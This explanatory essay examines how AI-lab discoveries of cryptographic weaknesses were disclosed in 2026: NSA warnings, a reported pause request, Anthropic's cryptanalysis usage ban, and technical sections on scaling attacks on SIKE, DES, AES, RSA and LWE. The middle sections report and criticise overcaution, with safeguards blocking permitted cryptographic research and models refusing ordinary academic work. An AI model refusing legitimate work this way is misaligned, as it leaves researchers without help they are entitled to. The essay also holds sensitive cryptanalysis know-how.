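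The usual reply is to announce at the start a deadline that the vendor can't extend. This works only if the researcher is free to publish when the deadline expires, and a company can take that freedom away, as Volkswagen did with an injunction. Researchers also risk prosecution. According to Lawfare, anti-hacking laws such as the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act often fail to distinguish criminals from people testing systems in good faith. The MD5 team protected itself by binding the browser makers to secrecy, though it is usually the researchers who are bound.

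Machine learning makes stalling riskier. According to another essay in Lawfare, AI tools help researchers find flaws and write working attacks faster, which leaves defenders less time to patch. An eight-month delay was easier to justify when few people could have found the same flaw in the meantime.

### Who gets to know early

Early notice also favours whoever receives it. Global Voices reports that Estonia's former president Toomas Hendrik Ilves claimed the manufacturer had warned its commercial customers but not its government customers. Google could protect its own email users on the day it announced the SHA-1 collision. In July 2026, Anthropic's advance copies to government and industry did no harm because none of the attacks they described threatened a system in use. But if an attack worked in practice against a deployed scheme, an intelligence agency that received an advance copy could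 read other countries' messages until the scheme was fixed.

Defenders of telling vendors first can answer that full publication also favours some people: attackers who can act faster than a hospital can update its software. Researchers can also reduce the unfairness by choosing recipients according to what they can repair, and by directly contacting users further down the supply chain. The ROCA researchers contacted Estonia directly in August 2017, though doing so in February would have helped more. But each added recipient makes a leak more likely, and repairs also reveal clues about the flaw. Microsoft, Google and others issued advisories about the affected security chips on 10 October, six days before the researchers' announcement.

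A sensible list of whom to tell first about a serious flaw in ML-KEM would start with the makers of Chrome and Safari, whose automatic updates could protect a large share of web traffic within weeks. The list couldn't include every company that has built ML-KEM into a router or a payment terminal, and most of those companies would learn of the flaw from the news.

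## The case for warning the public and withholding the method

In December 2026, most companies learned from the news that AI laboratories had found weaknesses in encryption the companies might be using. The US government told them what to switch to, but neither the government nor the laboratories said which schemes were weak, how the attacks worked, or when they would publish these details.

### The statements of 2 to 5 December

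On Wednesday 2 December, the NSA advised the owners, operators and suppliers of the country's most sensitive government networks to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. In a release quoted by Tsai, the agency said AI companies had told the government about discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. In *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, Paoletto quotes Edoardo Persichetti, who has done research in mathematical cryptography, as calling such a warning "quite rare".

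The same day, the NSA, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued a joint statement. After consulting the companies, they judged that recent AI advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat to that cryptography". Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle then issued a statement backing a faster move.

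On Saturday Anthropic and OpenAI said their researchers had separately found the weaknesses "in recent months" while testing unreleased models.

| Date | Who | What they disclosed | What they left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 December | NSA | AI companies had made discoveries that affect cryptography in use | Which schemes, and what kind of discovery |
| 2 December | The three agencies | No "immediate and widespread" threat | The same |
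| 3 December | NIST | Confidence in its post-quantum standards, and a faster timetable to come for retiring older ones | Which older schemes, and apparently the private findings altogether |
| 5 December | Anthropic and OpenAI | The weaknesses are mathematical and don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards | Which schemes, the methods and the exact dates of discovery |

The reassurance about post-quantum standards rests mainly on the word of the two companies, which say the new standards use different mathematics that doesn't share the weaknesses. NIST also expressed confidence, but Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, points out that NIST was apparently referring to Anthropic's published lattice papers, not the private findings. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which the NSA had briefed, did address those findings. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography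 flaws 'have always existed'*, reports that the centre's chief technical officer, Ollie Whitehouse, called the discovery new and valid and saw no immediate threat.

The agencies' phrase "immediate and widespread" is narrower than it sounds. If an attack needed months of a government's computing power for each key, it could threaten a few valuable targets now without being widespread, and the agencies' sentence would still be true. Nothing they published shows whether the real attacks need that much computing power.

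### Why a warning might be enough

Replacing a public-key scheme that has a mathematical flaw takes time, even for people who know the attack. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish moving their systems in the first half of 2027, after previously planning to take several years. An attacker wouldn't have to wait for the replacement to finish. The HAWK paper came with working code, and a similar paper about a widely used scheme might let readers decrypt messages they had already stored.

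Defenders can often act without knowing the method. In the ROCA case, users needed a tool to check whether their keys were weak, and the tool revealed the method. In December 2026, by contrast, nobody had to test a key. A large quantum computer would break both RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, the other main public-key method on the web, so companies had reason to replace both, whichever one the laboratories had weakened. The replacements were ready, and major browsers already used one of them, ML-KEM. If the weakness had been in ML-KEM, a warning without details would have been much less useful.

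This seems a convincing reason to withhold the method, provided that people act on a warning they can't check. The evidence on that is mixed. Eight large companies backed the government within a day, but at least some of them had more to go on than the public warning. Anthropic and OpenAI had made the discoveries, and Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, wrote that his company had received a briefing. Their quick response doesn't show what a hospital or a maker of payment terminals will do with only the press release. The MD5 case is discouraging, because some certificate authorities ignored four years of published warnings until researchers forged a certificate.

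Experts outside the government gave similar advice. They told Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, that there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but that businesses should still move quickly. If most companies follow such advice, they won't need a demonstration to persuade them.

A warning also alerts attackers that there is something to find. Anthropic's model had at first refused to attack AES because the search looked hopeless. In December 2026, a foreign laboratory deciding how to spend its computing budget no longer had that doubt about the cryptography that protects the internet. Staying silent would have avoided this but left everyone using the weak schemes.

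### How the target came out

The name of the weak scheme did not stay secret for long, if the reports are right. With its warning, the NSA published guidance for government networks and their contractors. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that the agency told operators to find and remove several encryption methods that it doesn't approve for government use, including some common on websites. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains the cryptographic library of the Go programming language, inferred from the methods the agency had flagged that the hidden discovery might be an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves that runs on ordinary computers.

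In elliptic-curve cryptography, the private key is a large number. The software computes the public key by adding a fixed point on a curve to itself that many times, using a special rule for adding points. An attacker who sees the public key has to work out the number of additions. For a well-chosen 256-bit curve, the best published method on an ordinary computer takes about 2^128 operations.

On 3 December the security writer Bruce Schneier added to a blog post that a reliable source had told him of a break in P-256, a 256-bit elliptic curve that NIST approves and much of the internet uses. Paul Grubbs, a cryptographer at the University of Michigan, notes in *Un cri de cœur chiffré* (2026) that The New York Times identified elliptic curves as an area of concern on 7 December. Neither company had confirmed this in the joint statement. Prince had meanwhile advised people to assume that RSA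 was also affected.

Schneier also warned that cryptographers use "broken" differently from most people. Cryptographers would call P-256 broken if somebody found an attack taking 2^100 operations, which is far too many to carry out. An attack taking 2^80 operations would need about 38,000 years at a trillion operations a second, but a million machines of that speed could finish it in two weeks. A security manager deciding how fast to move would want to know which of these the real attack is closer to, and that was the most useful fact the companies and agencies withheld. They could have given a rough number of operations without explaining the method, although attackers would then also have learned how powerful the method was.

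Soghoian describes what happened when the public lacked such facts. Academic cryptographers mostly stayed quiet about the private findings. Those who knew the details had, as Soghoian understands it, sworn to secrecy, and they risked losing access to their field's biggest event if they spoke. The public had to rely on people like Prince and Rob Joyce. Prince called the matter urgent, while Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought people were reading too much into the advisories and called the move a strategic priority rather than a tactical emergency.

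Organisations spent years changing and testing software before the year 2000, and Soghoian fears a rushed version of that Y2K upgrade. Replacing encryption in a hurry costs more and can take important systems down. This is a serious drawback of a vague warning, but publishing the method would have produced a bigger rush. A warning that named the scheme and gave a rough cost for the attack would have helped more, because operators could then have replaced the weakest systems first.

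Rumours about Anthropic's lattice result had already spread in November. *How to Respond Not if but When* (Knodel, 2026) recounts how Anthropic shared the work privately with several cryptographers. On 26 November, Nature published a story speculating about a possibly devastating breakthrough. Then a cryptic post on X linked to a new website, where the CIRG panel listed respected cryptographers and promised a statement. Many readers took the panel's existence as a sign of catastrophe. A day later Anthropic published, and the panel reported no practical break of the deployed standards.

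Knodel blames the commentators more than the secrecy, and argues that people should have waited for the disclosure and that journalists should consult independent cryptographers and standards bodies instead of repeating AI hype. That was reasonable advice in November, when the wait lasted days and ended with a paper that anyone could read. It is harder to follow when the finders have set no disclosure date and the independent cryptographers who know the answer can't discuss it.

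### The reported request to pause

Some officials apparently wanted to limit the research as well as its publication. Grubbs cites a Financial Times report of 4 December that the NSA had asked the leading laboratories to pause their work on breaking cryptography and leave any further work to small teams cooperating with the agency. The New York Times reported a similar request to OpenAI and Anthropic.

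Two days later, in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) reported for Axios that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the government they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not cracked it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. According to VandeHei, the Trump administration then asked them to pause. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the work.

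The NSA responded on 8 December. *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) describes the agency as pushing back on the reports. According to Grubbs's summary, the NSA said it works with the laboratories to protect their research and staff from foreign spies, and denied that it wants to slow technological progress. Both statements could be true even if the NSA had asked for a pause in one small field, especially if it feared theft. So the response, at least as Grubbs summarises it, doesn't settle whether the NSA made the request.

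VandeHei could not establish whether all the laboratories had paused. In their joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that their models had found the weaknesses but didn't mention a request to pause. They defended testing models for cryptographic ability before release, arguing that early discovery gives defenders time, and cited Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries. That suggests they had not agreed to stop altogether.

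Press accounts also differ on how forceful the government was. VandeHei wrote that it "asked", while Wheatley (2026), in *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research*, wrote that the agency told the labs to halt. The difference may matter less than it seems, because VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. A company that wants to release its next model therefore has a strong reason to grant a request from the same officials, even if no law requires it to.

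More formal controls may follow. Grubbs cites a Reuters report that the NSA is considering whether to require security clearances for sensitive AI-assisted cryptography research, limit what commercial users can do, and give itself privileged access to discoveries. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has endorsed government authority over such research and its publication. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, suggested on 8 December that the government might reserve some dangerous AI capabilities, including breaking encryption, for its own institutions and national laboratories.

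The private talks went on for months before the public warning. VandeHei dates them to the summer and says the NSA issued its warning sooner than the companies expected. Anthropic and OpenAI have withheld the exact dates on which they found the weaknesses, so outsiders can't tell whether the warning was prompt. The companies may have had a good reason, since a date could help a rival work out how strong a model the attack required. But in the ROCA case, a timeline exposed Infineon's four-month silence, and the public has no such timeline here.

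### Stopping models from helping

Withholding a paper does little good if a customer can ask the same model to find the attack again. The companies have therefore begun to restrict what their models will do.

OpenAI seems to have started with its own staff. The Information's *OpenAI Tells Researchers to Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math* reported that OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, had told researchers to stop using the company's AI on problems whose solutions might break cryptography. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Bans Crypto-Breaking Math Research, Warning a Breakthrough Could 'Melt the Internet'*, adds that Chen wanted any such work kept "need-to-know" and that OpenAI declined to comment. Chen may have been responding to the government's request or acting on his own judgement.

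In the joint statement, OpenAI and Anthropic promised stronger safeguards against requests for help with new attacks on widely used cryptography. These would apply both to the models they sell and to those they use in-house. The statement includes no details about which requests the models would refuse.

Anthropic's *Updates to our Usage Policy and cyber safeguards for cryptanalysis*, published on 8 December, prohibited customers from using Claude to develop new or improved ways of breaking widely used cryptography, or to solve the mathematical problems behind it. The company also put automatic safeguards on Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic bans Claude from developing new ways to crack encryption*, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said safeguards had to keep up with the models' rapid progress in mathematics and cryptography.

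Customers can still ask Claude to add encryption to an app, find bugs in cryptographic code or replace outdated settings. But Anthropic concedes that the safeguards may also block permitted work, including the design of new cryptography and related research in number theory and computational complexity. The safeguards apply even to members of the company's Cyber Verification Program.

Anthropic expects the safeguards to affect fewer than 0.006% of sessions on Opus, or about one in 17,000. That figure is a poor measure of the burden on cryptographers, because they are a tiny share of Claude's users. If one session in 17,000 involved serious research on attacks, the safeguards could block all of those sessions and still meet the estimate.

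The policy could also affect work like the SALSA team's. ML-KEM relies on a form of LWE, and Anthropic announced no exception for sparse secrets, small dimensions or ciphers with fewer rounds. Read literally, the ban might cover a student who wants help attacking an instance unlike any in deployed systems. It is unclear whether the ban would cover HAWK, because nobody had adopted it, but the safeguards also cover attacks on post-quantum replacements for today's algorithms.

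The government is urging everyone to move to ML-KEM and ML-DSA, and the argument for trusting these algorithms is that capable people keep trying to break them. But under the last part of the policy, most researchers outside Anthropic can't use its strongest models for that work, just as the rest of the world starts to depend on the algorithms.

### Grubbs's criticism and the replies to it

Grubbs published his essay on the day of Anthropic's announcement. He accepts that the safety concerns are legitimate, but thinks broad restrictions could be a catastrophe for public research. He believes the NSA has sought the "strangulation of independent, and especially academic, research in cryptography" for half a century, and that such restrictions could bring it about over time.

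He expects the people doing the repairs to be harmed first. Engineers need to understand an attack, find the systems it affects, compare replacements and design new ones, and the strongest models could help with all of this. Colleagues have told him that models now refuse ordinary academic work that they would have done a few weeks earlier. In the long run, he expects large companies such as Google and Oracle to negotiate exceptions, while start-ups and independent researchers go without.

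Grubbs thinks the early effects on universities will look trivial, because professors can go back to pen and paper. Later, some American cryptographers will move to Europe and others will join the AI companies, where their research will be in effect classified. Talented foreign students will study elsewhere. More of the people who could check an AI company's claims about encryption would then work for that company.

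Grubbs is partly forecasting rules that don't exist yet, and the ban in force in December 2026 is narrower than the one he fears. Anthropic can answer that its policy lets engineers fix flawed code and bring systems up to current practice, which covers much of a migration. It has also promised to reduce mistaken refusals. That answer is weaker for comparing replacements and designing new ones, because someone judging a new scheme has to try to break it, and Anthropic expects some design work to trigger the safeguards.

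The companies could also say that nobody has stopped anyone from thinking or publishing. A cryptographer can still find an attack by hand and post it the same day. The voluntary restraint that the NSA sought around 1980 applied to finished papers, which an author could still publish, whereas a model's refusal comes before there is a result to argue over. A researcher whose request Claude blocks by mistake can report it through a feedback command in Anthropic's coding tool. The *Bernstein* rulings would be little help to that researcher either, because they limited officials' power over publication and gave nobody a right to use a company's software.

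Goldwasser's argument creates a harder problem for the laboratories that use it. If slowing legitimate research does not stop adversaries, that is also a reason to let outside cryptographers use the models. The laboratories' best answer is that they can supervise a small team under tight security but can't tell which of millions of customers intend to publish an attack and which intend to use it. That justifies refusing anonymous customers, but it is a poor reason to refuse an academic cryptographer whom the laboratory has already checked.

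A narrower policy would let such people work on challenge instances and unadopted schemes. They would have to report anything that affected a deployed scheme before publishing it. Verification would favour established researchers, as Grubbs fears, and somebody would still have to decide what to do when an attack on a toy version also worked on the real one. But more independent people could test ML-KEM with the best tools.

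### A secret with no end date

The officials who receive the withheld method have a conflict of interest, because the NSA both protects American systems and reads other countries' messages. Soghoian points out that only people with access to classified information know whether the agency had already found these weaknesses. If it had and kept quiet to exploit them, the hurried migration was avoidable.

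The government has a procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, for deciding whether to reveal security flaws it finds. Soghoian thinks it is tilted towards secrecy and doubts that it covers attacks on the mathematics of cryptography. People have long been suspicious of the NSA. In 2014, after researchers disclosed the Heartbleed bug in a popular encryption library, Bloomberg cited two anonymous sources who said that the NSA had known about the bug for at least two years and had used it. The NSA denied this.

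The agencies can reply that they did warn the public this time, which an agency interested only in spying would not have done. They can also say that the companies brought them the discoveries, so the government was not the only one that knew. These are fair answers about December, but they don't address what the NSA might do with the method while other countries are still replacing their systems.

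Coordinated disclosure limits this risk because everyone knows when the secrecy will end. Anthropic and OpenAI could have promised to publish after a set number of years, or once most web traffic had moved to ML-KEM, but they made no such promise in their joint statement. Some delay is easy to defend. Even publishing after the migration would expose messages recorded before it, and a medical file or a diplomatic cable can stay sensitive for decades. The same reasoning could justify keeping the method secret for just as long, and during that time outside cryptographers could not study it to check whether the new standards share the weakness.

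## Does an attack on weakened parameters carry over to deployed ones?

Publishing attacks only on weakened schemes protects users only if the method fails or becomes impractically slow on the versions they use. A method that broke SIKE's small challenges in minutes also broke every proposed size within a day. By contrast, about 25 years of research has produced no useful attack on more than seven of AES-128's ten rounds.

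### Extending a cost curve

To estimate how much computation an attack needs at full size, researchers measure its running time at several small sizes, or count its operations, and take the base-2 logarithm of each figure. If the logarithm rises by about the same amount with each step up in size, they extend the line to full size.

Extrapolating from attacks on two weakened versions of a cipher can be badly wrong. In Fluri and colleagues' list of AES attacks, going from five rounds to six adds 24 bits to the attack's complexity. Adding another 24 bits would put seven rounds at 2^64, but the listed seven-round attack has a complexity of about 2^100.

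A formula for how the number of operations grows is better than a fitted line, but it can still be misleading at the sizes used in practice. Suppose an old attack takes 2^(0.3n) operations at size n and a new one takes n^(log n), where log is base 2. Since n = 2^(log n), the new attack takes 2^((log n)²) operations, so we can compare the attacks by their exponents, 0.3n and (log n)².

| n | Old attack, 0.3n | New attack, (log n)² | New attack, 10 × (log n)² |
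|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 19 | 36 | 360 |
| 256 | 77 | 64 | 640 |
| 1,024 | 307 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 1,229 | 144 | 1,440 |
| 16,384 | 4,915 | 196 | 1,960 |

In the third column, the new attack is slower at n = 64 but faster from about n = 192 upwards. Theorists usually write such a running time as n^(O(log n)), which leaves out a multiplier in the exponent. If that multiplier is 10, as in the last column, the new attack only becomes faster than the old one at about n = 5,000. The same formula can therefore describe an attack that somebody could run at n = 256 or an attack that nobody will ever be able to run.

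Faster hardware or better code speeds up an attack by roughly the same factor at every parameter size, so it removes a fixed number of bits from the security estimate. A better method of attack may remove more bits as the size grows. The attack on HAWK lowered the estimate by 26 bits for HAWK-256 and by at least 42 bits for HAWK-512.

### Two attacks on the same SIKE challenge

Microsoft offered prizes for breaking two small versions of SIKE, built on 182-bit and 217-bit primes. In 2021 Aleksei Udovenko and Giuseppe Vitto broke the 182-bit version with a meet-in-the-middle search. It took the equivalent of one processor core running for just under 10 years, and 256 tebibytes of storage. The work in such a search grows with the fourth root of the prime. Going from 182 bits to 434, the smallest size proposed for real use, therefore multiplies the work by 2^((434 − 182)/4), or 2^63, so the attack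 was no practical threat to SIKE at that size.

In 2022 Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke the same challenge in a different way. A SIKE user's secret is a map from one curve to another. The public key contains the second curve and where the map sends a few known points, because the other party needs this information to complete the exchange. Castryck and Decru used these points and a theorem from 1997 to test guesses about the map one small piece at a time.

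| Size of the prime | Purpose | Time on one core |
|---|---|---|
| 182 bits | Challenge | 4 minutes |
| 217 bits | Challenge | 6 minutes |
| 434 bits | Proposed for use | 62 minutes |
| 503 bits | Proposed for use | 2 hours 19 minutes |
| 610 bits | Proposed for use | 8 hours 15 minutes |
| 751 bits | Proposed for use | 20 hours 37 minutes |

The time grows with about the fourth power of the size from the top of the table to the bottom, so doubling the size multiplies the time by about 16. At that rate, no practical key length could have made the scheme secure.

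The 2021 search succeeded because the secret was short, whereas the 2022 attack used information that every SIKE public key contained. Judging the two attacks only by their target would have missed this difference and made them seem equally safe to publish.

### Adding rounds to DES and AES

DES, the US encryption standard from the 1970s, has a 56-bit key and 16 rounds. In 1990 Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published differential cryptanalysis, the method that Gohr later combined with a neural network. Differential cryptanalysis broke eight rounds of DES in minutes on a personal computer, and versions with up to 15 rounds faster than trying every key.

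Biham and Shamir had found a difference between two messages that reappears after two rounds of DES with a probability of about 1 in 234. Each repetition of this pattern multiplies the data needed by 234, or about 2^7.9. Attacking the full cipher took seven repetitions, and 234^7 is about 2^55, no better than searching for the key. In 1992 they published a way to get through the first round without increasing the data needed. This reduced the attack to six repetitions and about 2^47 chosen messages, so the method now broke full DES too.

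Each extra round of DES added a small, steady amount of work, so an attack on 15 rounds was good evidence that 16 rounds were also vulnerable. But the 16-round attack needed the victim to encrypt 2^47 eight-byte messages on request, about 1.1 petabytes in total. Brute force was easier in practice. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation built a machine that used it to find a DES key in 56 hours.

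Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen designed AES to resist differential cryptanalysis. AES replaces bytes using a lookup table, which turns a given input difference into a given output difference with a probability of at most 2^−6. They proved that any pattern of differences spanning four rounds must pass through the table at least 25 times, so its probability is at most 2^−150. A 128-bit block has only 2^128 possible values, so an attacker can't extend a pattern round by round as Biham and Shamir did.

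Attacks on five to seven rounds of AES use other regularities, which fade as the data gets more thoroughly mixed. By 2000 researchers had attacked seven rounds of AES-128 with almost as much work as trying every key. By 2013 Patrick Derbez, Pierre-Alain Fouque and Jérémy Jean had reduced the work to about 2^99, and Anthropic's July 2026 attack was 200 to 800 times faster than theirs. None of these improvements led to a useful attack on eight rounds. Much better attacks on a reduced cipher can leave the full cipher almost as secure as before, provided the designers had a good reason for choosing the number of rounds.

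### From RSA-896 to 2048-bit keys

RSA has no rounds, so an attack that factors a small key also works on a large one if the attacker has enough computing power. In 1991 the company RSA published a list of numbers as a factoring challenge. The number in each name counts either decimal digits, as in RSA-260, or bits, as in RSA-896.

| Number | Bits | Factored | Reported computation |
|---|---|---|---|
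| RSA-250 | 829 | February 2020 | 2,700 core-years |
| RSA-260 | 862 | September 2026 | 13.5 GPU-years |
| RSA-896 | 896 | September 2026 | 30 GPU-years |
| RSA-270 | 895 | November 2026 | Not given |

*RSA-250 Factored* (2020) gives the RSA-250 figure, and *Is RSA broken?*, a website that tracks progress towards 2048-bit keys, gives the others. Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, factored RSA-260 and RSA-270. For RSA-260, he used AI to help move existing factoring software onto graphics processors (GPUs). In *RSA-896* (2026), Stephen Weis, who works at Anthropic, reports factoring that number with Claude, 16 days after Lu's first record. According to Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*, Weis, like Lu, used AI to adapt existing software, which then ran for ten days.

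Hall, in *What’s the tech behind this new record-setting crypto crack?*, quotes a member of the RSA-250 team as expecting RSA-260 to take about three times as much computation. That would be roughly 8,100 core-years, so each GPU-year did the work of about 600 core-years. (A GPU costs far more to run than a processor core, so the saving in money was much smaller.) This was a gain in engineering. The algorithm underneath, the number field sieve, is the one that people used before, and its running time is roughly

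work = exp(1.923 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3))

where N is the number to factor. For 896 bits, ln N is 621, and its cube root is 8.53. The second factor is 6.43^(2/3), or 3.46. Multiplying gives 1.923 × 8.53 × 3.46 = 56.7, and e^56.7 is about 2^81.9. For 2048 bits the same steps give 1.923 × 11.24 × 3.75 = 81.0, or about 2^116.9.

A 2048-bit RSA key should be 35 bits harder to break than RSA-896, or about 3.5 × 10^10 times as hard. At 30 GPU-years for RSA-896, the 2048-bit key would take about 10^12 GPU-years, which is a million years on a million GPUs.

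The formula leaves out memory, communication between machines and other practical limits, so it gives only an order-of-magnitude estimate. It fits the recent records: it predicts that RSA-896 takes 2.6 times as much work as RSA-260, and the reported amounts differ by a factor of 2.2. The version of the formula matters more when the key sizes are further apart. *New RSA number factored* gives a 2048-bit key 2^34 times the work of RSA-260, while the formula above gives about 2^36.

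Some old systems still use 1024-bit keys, which by the formula are only 30 times harder to factor than RSA-896 and would take about 900 GPU-years. Scaling up Lu's estimate of about $400,000 for RSA-260 would put the cost at around $27 million. But such forecasts have been wrong before. The team that factored a 768-bit number in 2009 thought it reasonable to expect a 1024-bit factorization within ten years, and nobody has published one yet.

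Other attacks on old keys are getting cheaper. *Novel attack slashes computing power needed to crack textbook RSA cryptography* (Ferreira, 2026) describes an attack on RSA used without the padding that normally protects it. The attack is not very practical yet, but a government could afford it, and it might affect privacy services run by Apple and Cloudflare. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the company's agents cut the cost of forging signatures with 1024-bit keys and found a cheaper way to factor them. Keys of 2048 bits or more remain secure against both methods. A paper on these attacks therefore has some bearing on deployed systems, but only on those that should have changed their keys years ago.

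The 35-bit gap also applies only to the number field sieve. A large quantum computer would run Shor's algorithm, whose running time grows much more slowly with key size. The obstacle is building a reliable machine. Someone who had one could move quickly to larger numbers, even though the largest that *Is RSA broken?* lists for this method is 21, far short of a 617-digit number.

Londe (2026), in *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits*, estimates the resources for a hypothetical machine built from cat qubits, which resist one kind of error. Solving a 512-bit discrete-logarithm problem, which Londe proposes as an intermediate test, would take about 6,700 qubits and 21 minutes. Factoring a 2048-bit RSA key would take about 23,000 qubits and 3.14 days. That is 3.4 times as many qubits and about 215 times as long, much smaller increases than the factor of 3.5 × 10^10 for ordinary computers.

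### A new attack that was already known

SALSA and Cool & Cruel seemed to be new attacks, so cryptographers had no experience of how they would behave at larger sizes. *Cool + Cruel = Dual, and New Benchmarks for Sparse LWE* (Karenin, Kirshanova and colleagues, 2025) showed that Cool & Cruel is a version of an attack Martin Albrecht published in 2017.

In Albrecht's earlier dual attack, the attacker also reduced the table, guessed the secret's entries that correspond to the unreduced columns, and looked for results that cluster around zero. Cool & Cruel differs mainly in scaling and the order of the coordinates.

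The division between cool and cruel columns was familiar too. Standard lattice reduction leaves some of the starting vectors untouched, a pattern cryptographers call the Z-shape. The inventors of Cool & Cruel had claimed that their pattern was different, but Karenin and colleagues showed that the untouched vectors produce the cruel columns. Cryptographers already know how to predict the Z-shape, so they can estimate, without running the attack, how many cruel entries an attacker would face at a deployed size.

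The conclusion about SALSA is more tentative. Its network trains on the same reduced rows, and the step that recovers the secret resembles a procedure Regev had published. Karenin and colleagues say the network appears to perform a "black box dual attack", but they did not examine what a trained network computes.

They also challenged the 2024 benchmark, in which the older shortest-vector attack recovered nothing. Wenger and colleagues had left out a well-known shortcut for sparse secrets. An attacker can pick some columns at random, hope that the secret has only zeros there, delete them and solve the smaller problem. If that fails, the attacker picks again. With 128 entries, eight of them nonzero, and 38 deleted columns, the expected number of tries is

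(128 × 127 × … × 121) / (90 × 89 × … × 83) = 18.4

In the experiments it took 28 tries on average, and about 25 seconds on 94 processor cores.

For the benchmark's larger problems, Karenin and colleagues used a variant called Guess + Verify. It allows up to three nonzero entries among the deleted columns and uses graphics processors to test all the possibilities. The table compares it with the published results for Cool & Cruel.

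| Setting | Weight | Guess + Verify | Cool & Cruel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kyber, 12-bit modulus | 11 | 5 of 6, up to 6 GPU-hours | 2 of 10, at least 26 GPU-hours |
| Kyber, 12-bit modulus | 12 | 4 of 5, up to 30 GPU-hours | No result |
| Kyber, 28-bit modulus | 25 | 5 of 5, up to 164 GPU-hours | 1 of 10, at least 10,752 GPU-hours |
| Homomorphic, 26-bit modulus | 11 | 5 of 5, up to 10 GPU-hours | 1 of 10, at least 102 GPU-hours |

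Better hardware explains part of the difference. For the 12-bit and 26-bit settings, Karenin and colleagues used an H100, which is several years newer than the V100 processors in the 2024 benchmark. But for the 28-bit setting, they used consumer graphics cards about as old as the V100 and still needed about 65 times fewer GPU-hours.

At Kyber's real dimension and modulus, the highest-weight secret recovered so far has weight 12, and the attack that recovered it involves no training. The neural record is 9. This makes the SALSA papers less dangerous to publish than they first appeared, because anyone able to run SALSA could already do better with older published methods. Sparse secrets are still weak, though, and some designers of homomorphic encryption have proposed weights of only 22 to 24, relying on very large dimensions to compensate.

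One of the team's improvements shows how a speed-up can depend on the weakened setting. In their tests with large moduli, they rounded every number down to a modulus of 10 or 15 bits, which makes the arithmetic faster. Rounding adds an error for each nonzero entry of the secret. The total error is tolerable with 20 such entries, but the team doesn't think the trick would work without a sparse secret. ML-KEM's modulus also has only 12 bits, so rounding would gain little there.

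### What a network can learn from samples

There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that bigger networks alone will close the gap. The simplest relative of LWE is the parity problem, which uses a modulus of 2. The secret selects some of n input bits, and the output is 1 if an odd number of the selected bits are 1s and 0 otherwise. If the outputs contain no errors, Gaussian elimination finds the secret from about n samples.

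A learner that works only with averages over many samples can't efficiently find the secret behind a parity function. Any two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs, so an average that helps identify one secret gives almost no information about the others. In 1994 Avrim Blum and colleagues proved that, with d possible secrets, such a learner must measure at least about d^(1/3) averages, unless it can measure them more precisely than d^(−1/3).

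With 512 input bits, there are about 2^24 secrets with three 1s, and the limit is only about 2^8 averages. A typical ML-KEM-512 key has 352 nonzero entries. There are about 2^454 secrets with that many 1s, which raises the limit to about 2^151 averages.

Gradient descent, the usual way of training a network, is close to this kind of learning because each step averages over a batch of samples. Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Ohad Shamir and Shaked Shammah showed in 2017 that the gradients for a parity barely depend on which parity the network is supposed to learn. LWE with evenly spread inputs presents a similar obstacle, and SALSA's first version, trained on unreduced samples, recovered only secrets with no more than three or four 1s.

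These limits don't cover every possible network. Emmanuel Abbe and Colin Sandon proved in 2020 that a specially constructed network, trained on single samples with enough precision, can imitate any efficient algorithm. An attacker can also prepare the data first with lattice reduction, which combines individual samples, much as elimination does, so the limit on averages doesn't apply to it. The later SALSA attacks rely on this step to avoid the limit, so their further progress depends mostly on how far lattice reduction can go. If someone reported a network that recovered dense secrets from raw samples, designers would have good reason to take it seriously even at a toy size.

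### An attack that wins only at large sizes

Anthropic's lattice algorithm of November 2026 reverses the usual worry. It beats the older attacks only at sizes larger than those in use.

Let n be the size of a patterned block in the scheme's table and k the number of components in the secret. CIRG gives the algorithm's running time on a quantum computer as n^(poly(k) × log n), where poly(k) is a polynomial in k. If k stays fixed, this is n^(O(log n)), the kind of formula in the table at the start of this section. For large enough n, the algorithm is then faster than any attack whose running time is exponential in n.

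ML-KEM keeps n at 256 and gains security by raising k from 2 to 3 to 4, which makes the new algorithm's exponent larger.

At n = 256, log n is 8, so n^(log n) is 2^64, which would be alarming if the hidden multiplier in the exponent were 1. However, CIRG estimated that attacking the smallest version would take more than 2^1000 quantum operations. If the operation count had exactly this form, the multiplier would have to be above 1000/64, or about 15.6. An algorithm with that multiplier would start to need fewer operations than the imaginary 2^(0.3n) attack at n of about 9,000, some 35 times ML-KEM's block size. The panel used AI models to help improve the attack and estimate how many operations it would take, and it made assumptions that favoured the attacker.

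Anthropic and the CIRG panel differ slightly on whether the method could become a real-world threat. Otto (2026) reports in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that Anthropic tested the method and concluded it could not, although the company is now somewhat less confident in the underlying mathematics over the long run. CIRG has not ruled out such a threat.

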